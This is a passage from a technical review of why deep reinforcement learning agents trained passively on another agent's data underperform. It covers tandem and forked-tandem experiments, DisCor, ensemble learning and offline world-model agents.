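A learner can also combine recorded data with data from its own actions. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that a version of Q-learning that does this is efficient if the recordings cover a good policy and the environment has a sufficiently simple structure. In the lock example, the recordings would supply the right combination, which exploration is unlikely to find, and the agent's own attempts would expose any wrong combination that its network overrated.

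These guarantees do not explain why ordinary deep agents such as DQN succeed. DQN explores mostly at random and keeps a single set of estimates, whereas GOLF has to search through all the value functions that fit the data, which is impractical for a large network.

### Is interaction a regulariser?

Ostrovski and colleagues call interaction a "regularizer and stabilizer", which is fair in the broad sense used so far, but interaction works differently from weight decay. Weight decay minimises L(θ; D) + λ‖θ‖², where L(θ; D) is the loss of a network with weights θ on data D, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Interaction instead replaces D with D(θ), data that depend on the network's own behaviour, without adding a penalty.

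Interaction gives the network new information about the environment, whereas a penalty only restrains the network. Interaction is therefore closer to collecting more data than to regularising. Kumar, Gupta and Levine compare interaction to "hard negative" mining, in which a classifier trains on the examples it gets wrong.

In the decision with 18 actions, an agent can keep earning 1.0 without learning what the other 17 are worth. It only has to avoid them, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions could achieve that. Finding out whether one of them is worth 1.5 requires new data, which a penalty can't provide. The argument that interaction is "for the most part" necessary is therefore stronger for improving on the recorded player than for keeping a skill, yet the most striking experiments behind the conjecture concern the loss of a skill.

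Ostrovski and colleagues say that interaction works by creating a "dynamic equilibrium" between training the network and generating its data, but they do not define it mathematically or prove that it exists. One natural definition would be a set of weights that fits the data its own policy generates, so that further training changes nothing, though such weights may not exist.

Suppose an agent has two actions and a single weight w. It estimates their rewards as w and 2w, while the true rewards are 1 and −2. If it takes only the first action, training moves w to 1, and the second action then looks better, at 2. If it takes only the second action, training moves w to −1, which makes the estimates −1 and −2, so the first action looks better again and the agent keeps switching. Exploring on 10% of moves does not stop this, but at more than 20% there is a stable solution in which the agent prefers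 the first action.

If each update is small, w settles near 0 while the preferred action keeps changing, a dynamic equilibrium known as *chattering*. With 10% exploration, the agent then takes the losing action on about one move in five, twice the rate that exploration alone would cause.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in more general settings. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) shows that an ε-greedy agent with linear function approximation may have zero, one or several equilibria, depending on ε. It also gives a case where an equilibrium with the best policy exists but Q-learning can't converge to it. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) develop a theory of how such agents oscillate or end up with different policies on different runs, possibly including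 the worst one. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), when policies oscillate, there is no guarantee that any of them is good.

These results concern simple approximators and may not carry over to deep networks. The agent with one weight cannot represent both rewards correctly, but a large network could. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a study of how often deep agents change their preferred actions during training, cites this as a reason to doubt that classical oscillation explains the changes. For deep networks, the "dynamic equilibrium" therefore describes what successful agents seem to do, but there is no theory that predicts when they will do it.

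Interaction may itself need a regulariser. DAgger guarantees that one of the policies it produces is good, but not necessarily the last one. Cheng (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, disproves the common belief that such methods always converge and keep improving, and uses explicit regularisation to stabilise them. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for robots that learn from an expert while acting. It proves convergence only when the loss is curved strongly enough relative to how much the training problem shifts as the policy changes. A stronger regularisation penalty increases that curvature.

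### When acting fails to correct errors

Ostrovski and colleagues cite Kumar, Gupta and Levine for the idea of corrective feedback, but that paper's main claim is that Q-learning often lacks such feedback, even when the agent collects its own data.

Corrective feedback works well in a single decision because the agent trains on the true reward. In a longer game, Q-learning bootstraps, which means it updates its estimate for the current state using its estimate for the next one. If the estimate for the next state is wrong, revisiting the current state only reinforces the error. The agent has to correct the later state first, and it may visit that state much less often.

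Kumar, Gupta and Levine illustrate this with a small tree. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each level and receives a reward only when it leaves one of the four states at the bottom. If it chooses at random, it visits the root in every game but each bottom state in only a quarter of games. Early in training, the root's targets come from wrong estimates further down. If the estimates are stored in a table, this only delays learning, because the bottom estimates eventually become correct and the corrections spread upwards. In a network, the root shares weights with the bottom states, so frequent training on wrong targets at the root can undo the rare corrections at the bottom.

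They also prove a lower bound for a family of such trees with H levels. Even if the network can represent the best values almost perfectly, Q-learning may need on the order of γ^(−H) rounds of training, if it converges at all. The problem is how much weight each move gets when the agent's own behaviour sets the proportions, not missing data, since every possible move is available for training. With γ = 0.99, γ^(−H) is only 2.7 for 100 levels but about 23,000 for 1,000, so the bound matters mainly for long games.

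In experiments on small artificial environments, they again gave the agent every possible move and weighted the moves by how often its policies made them. When the weights came from the latest policy alone, the value error fell at first and then stalled well above zero. With weights from all past policies, as in a replay buffer, the error sometimes rose sharply and the agent's performance dropped, even after it had nearly reached the best possible return.

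Their remedy, DisCor, gives more weight to moves whose targets are probably accurate. A second network estimates the accumulated error Δ of each Q-value, by adding the current fitting error to γ times the estimated error at the next state. Each recorded move then receives a weight proportional to

exp(−γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ)

where a′ is the action the agent currently prefers in the next state s′, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. A move that ends the game has no next state, so its target is exact and it gets full weight. If γΔ/τ is 2 for some other move, that move gets only 14% as much. Learning therefore tends to start at the end of the game and work backwards. For the family of trees in the lower bound, Kumar, Gupta and Levine prove that the number of rounds now grows only polynomially with H.

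On a benchmark in which one agent learns ten robot tasks together, DisCor had a 50% higher success rate than the same algorithm without reweighting. It also usually improved on DQN in the three Atari games tested, but the gains on standard robot control tasks were small. Its error estimates are imperfect, and in the small environments a version that used the true errors did even better. DisCor cannot add missing experience, because it only reweights moves the agent has already made.

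This counterexample shows that interaction does not guarantee correction, but it does not settle whether fixed data cause the collapse that Ostrovski and colleagues observed. The collapse also occurred when they trained the network on the returns actually collected, without bootstrapped targets that could be wrong. Their acting agents learned to play well with ordinary Q-learning and an ordinary replay buffer, so corrective feedback evidently worked well enough in those games without reweighting.

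## Experiments in which two agents learn from the same data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when pairs of kittens shared a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism carried the other in step with it, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, Held and Hein put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the drop from the shallow side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move by itself to develop such skills.

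Other researchers had difficulty repeating the result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens toy cars to watch, and the kittens learned to judge depth, so the original riders may have paid too little attention. This objection does not apply to the experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues, which took only its design from Held and Hein. Its two agents are networks that make the same updates on the same examples, so there is no difference in attention between them.

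### Three kinds of data for a one-legged robot

Two years before Ostrovski and colleagues, Fujimoto and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint. DDPG cannot compare every possible action, so it trains a second network, the actor, to output whatever action the value network rates highest. Training therefore pushes the actor towards overestimated actions, much as DQN's greedy choice favours them.

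Fujimoto and colleagues trained passive agents on three sets of a million moves each. For the "final buffer" experiment, they recorded everything another DDPG agent did while it learned, and added heavy random noise to its actions (a setting of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1) so the data would cover many states and actions. In the "concurrent" experiment, a passive agent trained alongside an active one, and both learned from the active agent's growing buffer. For the "imitation" experiment, they trained 15 agents, chose the five best as experts and recorded their play.

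In all three experiments, the passive agents did much worse than the agents that had produced the data. In the concurrent experiment, which most resembles the carousel, the gap was large in all five runs. The passive agents' value estimates were also unstable or grew without limit, while the active agent's stayed steady.

A weak regulariser, weight decay of 0.01 on the value network of these DDPG agents, did not prevent this. The expert data contained what an agent needed to play well, since a network that simply copied the expert's actions did better on them than any other method in the comparison. DDPG instead searched for the actions with the highest estimated value, which led it away from the expert's actions.

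However, DDPG, an ordinary value-based method that uses a deep network, did not always fail on fixed data. It learned two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 random moves. Random play covers most of what can happen in such small tasks.

### The tandem effect

Ostrovski and colleagues made the concurrent experiment stricter. In their *tandem* design, two networks with the same architecture start from different random weights and train on the same batches in the same order. Only the active agent's moves enter the buffer. The passive agent plays only in tests, from which neither agent learns.

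Most of their agents use Double-DQN, a variant of DQN that computes its targets as

r + γ Q̄(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

The current network, Q, picks the next action, and an older copy, Q̄, estimates that action's value. If Q overrates an action by chance, Q̄ may not, so the target tends to be less inflated than with a plain maximum. These agents therefore already had some protection against overestimation.

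A full run lasted 200 iterations of one million steps each, with a buffer that held the latest million moves. After each iteration, both agents played a test of 500,000 steps. Ostrovski and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. Most of the follow-up experiments used four games, with at least five runs of each: *Breakout* and *Pong*, which are easy for such agents, and *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, which are harder.

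The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for their active partners. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the *tandem effect*. They also found it in four small control tasks, in five simplified Atari-style games and in R2D2, an agent with memory. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* later reported it for agents that learn a model of their environment.

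The two networks tended to agree on the value of the actions that the active agent preferred, but agreed less on the value of the others. After 100 million steps they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of recorded states, on average across the 57 games. This does not necessarily mean that the passive agent learned badly, since several actions are about equally good at many moments in an Atari game, and two separately trained active agents might disagree often too. But it does show that training on identical data does not determine which action a network will prefer.

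In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and this got worse as training went on. The tandem effect appeared in many more games, so overestimation cannot fully explain it.

The data in these experiments changed constantly as the active agent learned, so the tandem effect cannot result from training on fixed data. The passive agent lacked data that changed in response to its own errors. The ordinary tandem experiment therefore supports the claim about interaction more directly than the claim about fixed distributions.

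### Bootstrapping: the same targets, but different play

Ostrovski and colleagues considered bootstrapping, the data and function approximation as possible causes of the tandem effect. Bootstrapping was an obvious candidate because it spreads errors from one estimate to others.

To test it, they replaced parts of the passive agent's target formula with the active agent's networks. In one version, an older copy of the active agent's network supplied the value of the next action. In another, the active agent's current network chose the next action, and a third version combined both changes. In the third version, the two agents' networks trained on identical inputs with identical targets. The active agent learned to play well, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as *Pong*.

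When the passive network learned with values from the active agent, it no longer overestimated relative to its partner. It gave lower estimates than its partner when only the choice of next action came from the active agent. But the passive agents still played much worse than their partners in every version. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies this gap in performance but does not cause it.

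Two similar networks can train on the same inputs and targets and still end up very different, because the test here depends on actions that are rare in training. In supervised learning, they would probably do about equally well on a test, because the test inputs would resemble the training inputs. The active agent collects data that correct its own network's mistakes, but the passive network makes different ones. Suppose the active network overrates firing in some situation. The active agent fires, the poor result goes into the buffer, and both networks train on it. Now suppose the passive network instead overrates moving left, which the active agent rarely does there. The batches then contain hardly anything that would lower that estimate.

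This experiment shows that an agent can fail without bootstrapping from its own errors, but not that bootstrapping is harmless. Bootstrapping plays a bigger role in experiments with far larger datasets, which a later section covers.

### Data: more exploration helps more than a bigger buffer

If rare actions are the problem, an active agent that explores more should produce better data for the passive agent. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the exploration rate ε from 0.001 to 0.1. A buffer of a million moves contains about 1,000 random ones at the lowest rate and about 100,000 at the highest. The passive agent's score, as a share of the active agent's, rose substantially as ε increased.

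Part of that rise could be an artefact. Random moves can also lower the active agent's score in games that require precision, which would raise the passive agent's share even if it had learned nothing more. A version of the experiment with a frozen player, described below, avoids this problem and gave a similar result.

Randomness in the game itself had no such benefit. The tandem effect stayed about the same with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes events less predictable, but the agent still chooses the same kinds of actions, so the data contain no more examples of other actions.

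Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent draw on the latest two or four million moves, while the active agent still used only the latest million. The larger buffer helped a little, mostly by delaying the point at which the passive agent fell far behind. Results on the small control tasks were similar. Four million moves is only a fiftieth of what an active agent experiences in a full run, so the experiment provides little evidence about recordings of whole training runs. In another variant the passive agent trained partly on its own play, and the next section describes how much of that it needed.

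### Function approximation: which parts of the network matter

The passive network has the same architecture as the active one, so it can represent a good policy. To test whether it could learn one by example, Ostrovski and colleagues trained it to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. The performance gap between the two agents shrank greatly and disappeared in some games but not in others.

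The paper presents this as evidence about the network, but it may be equally strong evidence about the data. The main change from the experiment with identical targets is that the network now receives a target for every action instead of just one. Supplying the missing targets removes most of the failure. The rest may come from states the active agent seldom visits or from small copying errors.

Both agents played better when the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, was Adam rather than the older RMSProp, but the relative gap between them hardly changed. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, also found with both optimisers that passive agents mostly did far worse than active ones. Ostrovski was a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication. Gulcehre and colleagues also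 found that the last hidden layer of the passive networks effectively used fewer independent features, but the difference was too small to explain how much worse the passive agents played.

The results on network size are hard to interpret. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the size of both networks on small control tasks. For CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, they used up to two hidden layers with 4, 128 or 512 units each. According to their main text, the gap between the agents was smaller in wider networks and larger in deeper ones. They suggest that a wider network has less need to treat different inputs alike, while a deeper one may tend towards overly simple solutions.

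The paper's appendix extends this to four tasks. It says the results mostly match those for CartPole, but then describes the opposite pattern, with passive agents doing relatively better in deeper networks and worse in wider ones. This is probably a slip, with "performance" written instead of "gap". The accompanying blog post repeats the main text's version. Even if that version is right, it is weak evidence, because the tasks are tiny and changing the network also changed how well the active agent played.

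In a more informative experiment on Atari games, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent use the first one, two, three or four layers of the active agent's five-layer network and train only the rest. The more layers the agents shared, the better the passive agent played. When it trained only the last layer, which computes weighted sums of the fourth layer's outputs, it matched the active agent.

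This suggests that learning new features from passive data causes much of passive agents' poor performance. But the active agent's interaction kept improving the shared layers, so the passive agent benefited indirectly. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the passive agent did well because it had less to train or because the active agent had trained most of its network.

Changing the learning algorithm also changed the outcome. Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns instead of only their average, as the passive partner of a Double-DQN agent. The passive QR-DQN agent matched the active agent in *Space Invaders* and beat it in *Breakout*, but it was worse or less stable than the usual passive agent in *Pong* and *Seaquest*. These results show that a passive agent can learn to play well from another agent's data alone, though this depends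 on the game and the algorithm in ways nobody has explained. They do not rule out a benefit from interaction in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, because an active QR-DQN agent might have scored higher in both games.

### A skilled agent loses its skill

The *forked tandem* design directly tests the conjecture about fixed distributions. Ostrovski and colleagues train an agent in the usual way for 25, 50 or 100 iterations, then make an exact copy of it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the original's games for the rest of the 200 iterations.

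The copy started with the original's skill and trained on an endless supply of new games played by an agent with those same initial weights, so it did not need to learn anything new to keep its score. Yet its play got worse quickly in all but the easiest games, so passive training prevented the agent from keeping a skill as well as from acquiring one.

Fujimoto and colleagues had suggested that differences between the agents' initial policies were enough to set off the failure, and the earlier experiments left that explanation open. The forked experiment rules it out. Its two agents start out identical, so the training itself must make them diverge.

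It can do so because an agent's weights keep changing during training. Its targets shift and its estimates never fit them perfectly, so each batch changes the weights a little. Each change also alters the estimates for actions that the frozen player rarely takes, and that player's games contain little data that would correct them.

Ostrovski and colleagues also froze the buffer instead of the player, so the copy trained only on the last million moves before the fork. It collapsed as well, but more slowly than with an endless stream of new moves.

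Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the slower collapse to variety in the data. The agent was still changing while it filled the buffer, so those million moves come from many slightly different policies. An ε-greedy player with frozen weights ranks the same action highest every time it reaches a given state, no matter how long it plays.

To get an endless supply of varied data, the researchers ran an experiment they call "Groundhog day". The original keeps learning after the fork, but they reset it to its weights at the fork after every iteration of a million steps. The copy, which trains on all the resulting data, did better than with the frozen player, but not clearly better than with the frozen buffer.

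This is a severe test because the copy and the other agent start with the same weights, and the data contain the other agent's attempts to correct its own errors. Those corrections were evidently not close enough to the ones the copy needed. Once the copy's weights had drifted from the other agent's, it made different errors from those the other agent was correcting.

To test the effect of exploration in the fixed data, Ostrovski and colleagues forked the agents after 50 iterations and then changed only the frozen player's exploration rate. The copy kept its skill much better when the player made more random moves. The player had already finished training, so more exploration could not have made it a weaker starting point. This result therefore avoids the artefact in the earlier comparison.

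If more exploration slows the decline, some broader distribution might prevent it, which weakens the words "almost any" in the conjecture. Exploration rates in the ordinary tandem experiments went no higher than 0.1. The main forked experiments covered only four games, one of which, *Pong*, was largely an exception. The ordinary tandem experiment covered 57 games, but its data were not fixed. The evidence is therefore strong for narrow distributions produced by a nearly greedy player, but extending the conclusion to almost all fixed distributions is a guess, as the term "working conjecture" indicates.

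### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

The copies in these experiments used Q-learning, which tries to estimate the value of the best possible play. This may be why they lost their skill, and an agent that only had to estimate the value of the play in its data might have kept its skill.

Ostrovski and colleagues therefore repeated the forked experiment with SARSA, for which the frozen player's games are strictly on-policy data. The copy's play collapsed just as badly. SARSA still bootstraps, so they also trained the copy by ordinary regression on Monte Carlo targets, the returns the frozen player collected.

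The average error of the predicted returns fell and stayed low during the regression, but the agent's play collapsed completely. Ostrovski and colleagues wondered whether the original network's weights were a poor starting point, because they had been trained for choosing actions rather than predicting returns. They repeated the experiment with a newly initialised network, which also learned to predict the returns well but never played better than random.

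A small calculation shows how an agent can predict so well and play so badly. Suppose that in each state the frozen player's favourite action is worth 10.0 and five others are worth 9.8 each. The difference is small because these values assume that the player goes back to playing well after one such action. Suppose also that the network estimates the favourite's value exactly, but its estimates for the other five have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If these five actions make up 1% of the data, the average absolute error over the data is only 0.004. But in 88% of states, the network rates at least one of them above the favourite, so a greedy agent chooses a worse action.

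One such move would reduce the return by only 2%. But the agent is likely to make another odd move in the next state, and another after that, so it never makes the recovery on which the value of 9.8 was based.

The low error on the data therefore does not reveal the collapse. On-policy data are also not enough. As Ostrovski and colleagues point out, the data need to overlap with the behaviour of the policy that training *produces*, which may differ greatly from the policy that generated them. Textbooks often explain methods like DQN as a cycle in which an agent evaluates its policy and then improves it by acting greedily on the result. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that this explanation is at best incomplete if one such step ruins a good policy even with unlimited data from that policy.

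Later results weaken the claim that Q-learning is no worse than the alternatives. Gulcehre and colleagues forked agents after 50 million frames and compared Q-learning with regression on returns and with behaviour value estimation, which estimates the value of the policy in the data. Play got worse with all three methods, which confirms that the decline does not require Q-learning, but in most games the decline was smaller with the other two. Some of the damage in the main experiments therefore seems to come from the way Q-learning builds targets from its own highest estimates.

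All the passive agents in the forked experiments choose the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves. The failure with Monte Carlo targets occurs at this step. An agent that learned to copy the frozen player's moves would not compare values, and on Hopper copying worked well with data on which DDPG failed. The results of the forked experiments therefore apply to deep agents that choose greedily among estimated values, and do not show that a network loses a skill whenever it trains on fixed data.

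### Limiting what the network can change

Ostrovski and colleagues ran one forked experiment that bears on whether interaction is the only remedy. They again restricted how many layers the copy could train, but this time they froze the other layers at the fork. After that, neither agent's interaction could improve the frozen layers, which removes the ambiguity in the version with shared layers.

The copy collapsed almost as badly when it could train two or more layers as when it could train all five, but its decline was much milder when it could train only the last one. This last copy learned only from a frozen player's data, with no explicit penalty. Restricting the network therefore prevented much of the decline that interaction prevents in other experiments.

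The features in the frozen layers had come from earlier interaction, so this experiment does not show that an agent can learn a game from recordings alone. But freezing layers is an example of the "additional inductive bias" for which the conjecture makes an exception. Agents with the same data, starting skill and learning rule got very different results depending on how many layers could change, so the exception matters, and fixed data alone do not determine whether an agent collapses.

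### More training makes the passive agent worse

A passive agent might fail only because it has not trained enough on data that are harder to learn from. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent in the ordinary tandem experiment extra updates for each update of the active agent. More updates made it play worse. This fits the comparison with over-fitting, although the data stream kept changing in this experiment.

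In the forked experiments, the copies trained passively for 100 to 175 iterations, depending on when the fork took place. That is long by the standards of such research (a single Atari run took about four and a half days on a graphics processor), but the conjecture concerns training that continues "indefinitely". The difference hardly matters for the copies that collapsed, because they collapsed early and longer training would change the result only if they recovered. It matters more for the exceptions, such as an agent that still plays *Pong* well at the end of its run, or a copy that trains only its last layer and declines slowly. These might collapse later or settle at a stable level, and 200 iterations are too few to tell which.

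## Experiments that vary the share of self-generated data

If self-generated experience prevents the failure, as conjectured, the gap between the active and passive agents should shrink as the passive agent trains on more of its own play.

Ostrovski and colleagues varied the share of self-generated data by letting two agents play and giving each its own replay buffer. One agent trained only on its own buffer, and the other trained on a random mixture from both. When 10% to 20% of the mixture came from its own play, the second agent performed much closer to the first, and at 50% the gap disappeared.

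The one-tenth figure is the share of self-generated data in the training batches. The second agent kept playing throughout to fill its buffer, but trained on little of what it did. The experiment therefore suggests that an agent can tolerate a lot of another agent's data, but it does not show whether an agent can manage with little interaction.

### Agents that do a tenth of the playing

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied ensembles, which are teams of agents that share their data. Researchers use ensembles because a varied team explores more of a game than one agent does. In the main experiments, a randomly chosen member of a ten-network team played each game, and all ten networks trained on everything in a common buffer, so each generated only about 10% of its training data.

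In most of 55 Atari games, the individual members of the ten-member ensemble played worse than a single Double-DQN agent trained on the same amount of data. Results were similar in three of four simulated robot tasks. Lin and colleagues call this the "curse of diversity". A majority vote among the members often made up for the lower scores. Earlier researchers mostly reported the vote's score, so they could easily have missed the problem.

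To test whether the low share of self-generated data caused the ensemble members' poor performance, Lin and colleagues designed the "*p*%-tandem". Two agents share one buffer and train on the same batches. The passive agent plays each episode with probability *p*%, and the active agent plays the rest. With *p* = 10, the passive agent did much worse than the active one. The gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, and games with a large gap in one comparison tended to have a large gap in the other.

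The two gaps are comparable because a single agent is equivalent to an ensemble of ten identical members. The 10%-tandem is then equivalent to an ensemble with nine identical members and one different member, while the real ensemble has ten different members. If the different member in the tandem learns poorly from data generated by the nine identical ones, a member of the real ensemble will probably have similar trouble learning from data generated by nine members that differ from it and from each other.

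Both agents in the *p*%-tandem train on the same data, so coverage is the same for both. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap between them comes from how far the data depart from each agent's own policy. This holds if coverage is a property of the data alone, as they define it. But a greedy agent needs data that cover the states it will visit and the actions it will choose, and by that standard the shared buffer serves the active agent well and the passive agent badly. The experiment rules out a poorer dataset as the explanation, but it can't distinguish a lack of self-generated data from a lack of relevant data.

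One comparison suggests that broader data help. The ensemble members and the passive agent in the 10%-tandem each generated only a tenth of their data, but the ensemble members got the rest from a more varied set of policies and performed better. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage was probably responsible, though they did not test this separately.

A tenth of the play probably leaves such a gap because one network has to fit the whole batch, and nine tenths of the batch concerns situations that the active agent gets into. If the passive agent overrates a move, its own games will contain the disappointing results, but those results have little weight in training. Long waits between an agent's turns seem less important, since ensemble members did no better when Lin and colleagues switched them at every step instead of after every game.

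### The share of the batch and the number of moves

The two experiments seem to disagree about how much 10% self-generated data helps. Their results are partly compatible, because a gap can shrink a lot and still be large, and Lin and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as *p* increased. But the designs also differ in how many different moves of its own the agent learns from.

With the usual DQN settings, an agent trains on a batch of 32 moves after every four steps, so training draws each move in the buffer about eight times on average. In the 10%-tandem, the passive agent makes one move in ten, and training draws each of these about eight times too. In the experiment with separate buffers, the second agent makes a move at every step, assuming that both agents play at the normal rate. At a 10% share, training draws each of its moves 0.8 times on average. The agent's own moves make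 up the same share of the batch in both experiments, but with separate buffers it has ten times as many different moves of its own to learn from.

Lin and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two quantities. They drew each ensemble member's training batch from its own moves alone half the time, and from the whole buffer otherwise. This raised the average share of self-generated data from 10% to 55% without any additional play, but the members still fell short of a single agent's performance by just as much.

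| Experiment | Own data in training batches | Own moves per 100 steps | Average uses of each own move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buffers, 10% mixture | 10% | 100 | 0.8 | Gap much smaller |
| Separate buffers, even mixture | 50% | 100 | 4 | No gap |
| Shared buffer, 10%-tandem | 10% | 10 | 8 | Large gap |
| Ensemble of ten, own moves drawn more often | 55% | 10 | 44 | No improvement |

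About half of the batch was self-generated both in the even mixture, which closed the gap, and in the last experiment, which had no benefit. The last experiment repeated the same few moves 44 times, which evidently doesn't replace making new ones. The two studies had different designs, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the amount of new experience matters more than the self-generated share of the batch.

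With separate buffers, the agent that trained on the even mixture matched one that trained only on its own play. This is more informative than finding no gap with a shared buffer at *p* = 50, where the two agents have identical roles and the gap between them would vanish on average even if both played badly.

Lin and colleagues reduced the curse of diversity while keeping the share of self-generated data at a tenth. They gave each network extra outputs that learn the value estimates of the other nine members. These outputs don't affect the agent's actions, but learning them improves the features that the network computes from its input. In a task with a simulated humanoid robot and a small buffer, this cut the members' shortfall from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. Adding the same number of weights alone had almost no effect. Better features can apparently replace some of the missing interaction,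 but two other methods of improving them brought no clear gain.

### Agents that practise in a learned model

The agents discussed so far learn values directly from recorded moves. DreamerV3 instead learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action, and trains its policy entirely on sequences the world model generates. The laws of a simulated environment are the same whoever acts in it, so this approach might seem to suit fixed data.

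A policy trained in a learned model can exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the policy learns to walk into the wall. An active agent soon hits the real wall, and the collision enters its data and corrects the model. A passive agent keeps training in the uncorrected model.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* compares three kinds of DreamerV3 agent on 31 tasks, nine of which appear twice, once with images as input and once with sensor readings. The active and tandem agents correspond to the active and passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues. The third kind, which this study calls passive, starts training with the active agent's entire history, including its best runs, and draws its own batches from that history.

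Both kinds of offline agent generally did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem agents. The passive agents sometimes learned faster at first because they had successful runs to learn from right away, but in some tasks their performance later fluctuated or fell. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median location along its route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent, so both offline agents had strayed into places where their models had less data to learn from. At one point the passive agent's model produced an image of the agent near the goal when it was somewhere else.

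An accurate model did not always solve the problem. When the tandem agents used the active agent's current world model at every step of training, the gap almost disappeared in a task with a hopping robot but remained large with a four-legged one. Passive agents given the active agent's finished model, with its weights frozen, did not benefit in this way. This is probably because the model had been corrected for the mistakes of the active agent's policy, and a new policy found other errors to exploit.

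The researchers split the active agent's history in half and treated the second half, which consists mostly of high-scoring runs, as expert data. Passive agents that trained only on this half did worse than those that trained on the full history. A mixture of both halves that was no larger than the expert data generally gave better results than the expert data, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the difference. The expert runs repeat a few ways of solving the task and contain little about what happens after a mistake.

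### How much self-generated data restores performance

The same study then let passive agents add some of their own play at regular intervals, up to 1%, 10% or 50% of the size of the original data. The 10% schedule was enough to bring performance back to the active agent's level. The new data accumulated gradually, so halfway through training they made up less than 5% of the buffer.

The 1% schedule was less reliable. Performance swung widely in some tasks and was occasionally worse than with no self-generated data, so increasing the share from zero does not always help. The researchers suggest that the agent improved after each addition, then began to over-fit the old data again before the next. They also suspect that a handful of unfamiliar runs may disturb the model without correcting it.

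Since the required amount differed between tasks, the researchers also tried an adaptive schedule. Every 5,000 steps, the agent played four test games, and the researchers computed

ratio = (model's error on the test games) / (model's error on the recorded data)

A ratio above 1.35 meant the agent was probably visiting places its model did not cover, so it collected another 2,000 steps of its own play. This worked about as well as the 10% schedule and added only 5.67% self-generated data on average. The amount ranged from zero in two tasks to about 20% in one where a robot arm had to reach a small target using camera images.

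The 5.67% excludes the test games, which the agent had to play but did not train on. In tasks with 500-step games, four tests take 2,000 steps for every 5,000 steps of training, far more than the data the agent added. The schedule saves training data, but a hospital that could not let an agent act could not use it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and would prefer a test that needs no interaction.

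A few per cent of self-generated data was enough here, whereas an agent that did a tenth of the playing in the Atari experiments still lagged. Two of the many differences between the studies probably matter. First, the DreamerV3 agents permanently kept their own play and another agent's whole history, while the Atari buffers held only the latest million moves. Second, correcting a world model improves the predictions for every policy that practises in it, so one collision with a wall can correct many imagined plans.

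### Data from an agent that explores

The strongest challenge to the claim that interaction is necessary comes from passive agents that had better data but never trained on their own play. The researchers collected these data with an agent that sought out situations its world model could not yet predict. They measured this by training several predictors, and rewarded the agent wherever their predictions differed. While exploring, the agent also trained a second policy for the task itself, which it used only in tests.

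Passive agents trained on the explorer's data generally outperformed the explorer's task policy, and in some tasks they matched an active agent trained on the task in the usual way. The tandem agents mostly did about as well as the explorer's task policy, so the tandem effect largely disappeared.

The passive agents' win over the explorer matters less than their results against the ordinary active agent. The explorer's task policy did not collect data either, so neither side learned from its own attempts at the task, and the passive agents had the complete dataset from the start. The ordinary active agent trained entirely on data it generated itself, and passive agents sometimes matched it without generating any.

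Agents trained on purely exploratory data did far worse in two hard tasks, running with a four-legged robot and picking up and placing an object. Much of the data collected for those tasks was irrelevant to them. Rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploring and doing the task gave better results. Equal weights worked best for running, while picking and placing needed 90% of the weight on exploration.

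### Own data or relevant data?

A training step depends only on what is in the batch, so if a stranger made the same moves the agent would have made, the network's weights would change in the same way. Self-generated data helps because it shows the results of the actions the agent prefers while it still prefers them, not merely because the agent produced it.

A fixed dataset can replace a learner's own trials only if it already contains the results of the actions the network will wrongly prefer, and nobody knows in advance which actions those will be. In a small maze, an explorer can visit nearly every place, so the data will cover most mistakes. A four-legged robot can move its joints in so many ways that an explorer records only a small fraction of them, and most of those are of no use for running. This fits where exploratory data has succeeded and failed.

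On this reading, interaction provides relevant coverage with little extra data. The adaptive agents added an average of about 57,000 steps of their own play per million recorded steps, and this helped more in the difficult tasks than a million steps of pure exploration. Training without interaction by the learner requires much broader data, which some other agent must first collect by interacting. For large problems, collecting enough data this way may be infeasible, and the learner's own interaction would then be necessary in practice. This is a weaker claim than that a network becomes unstable on almost any data it did not generate itself.

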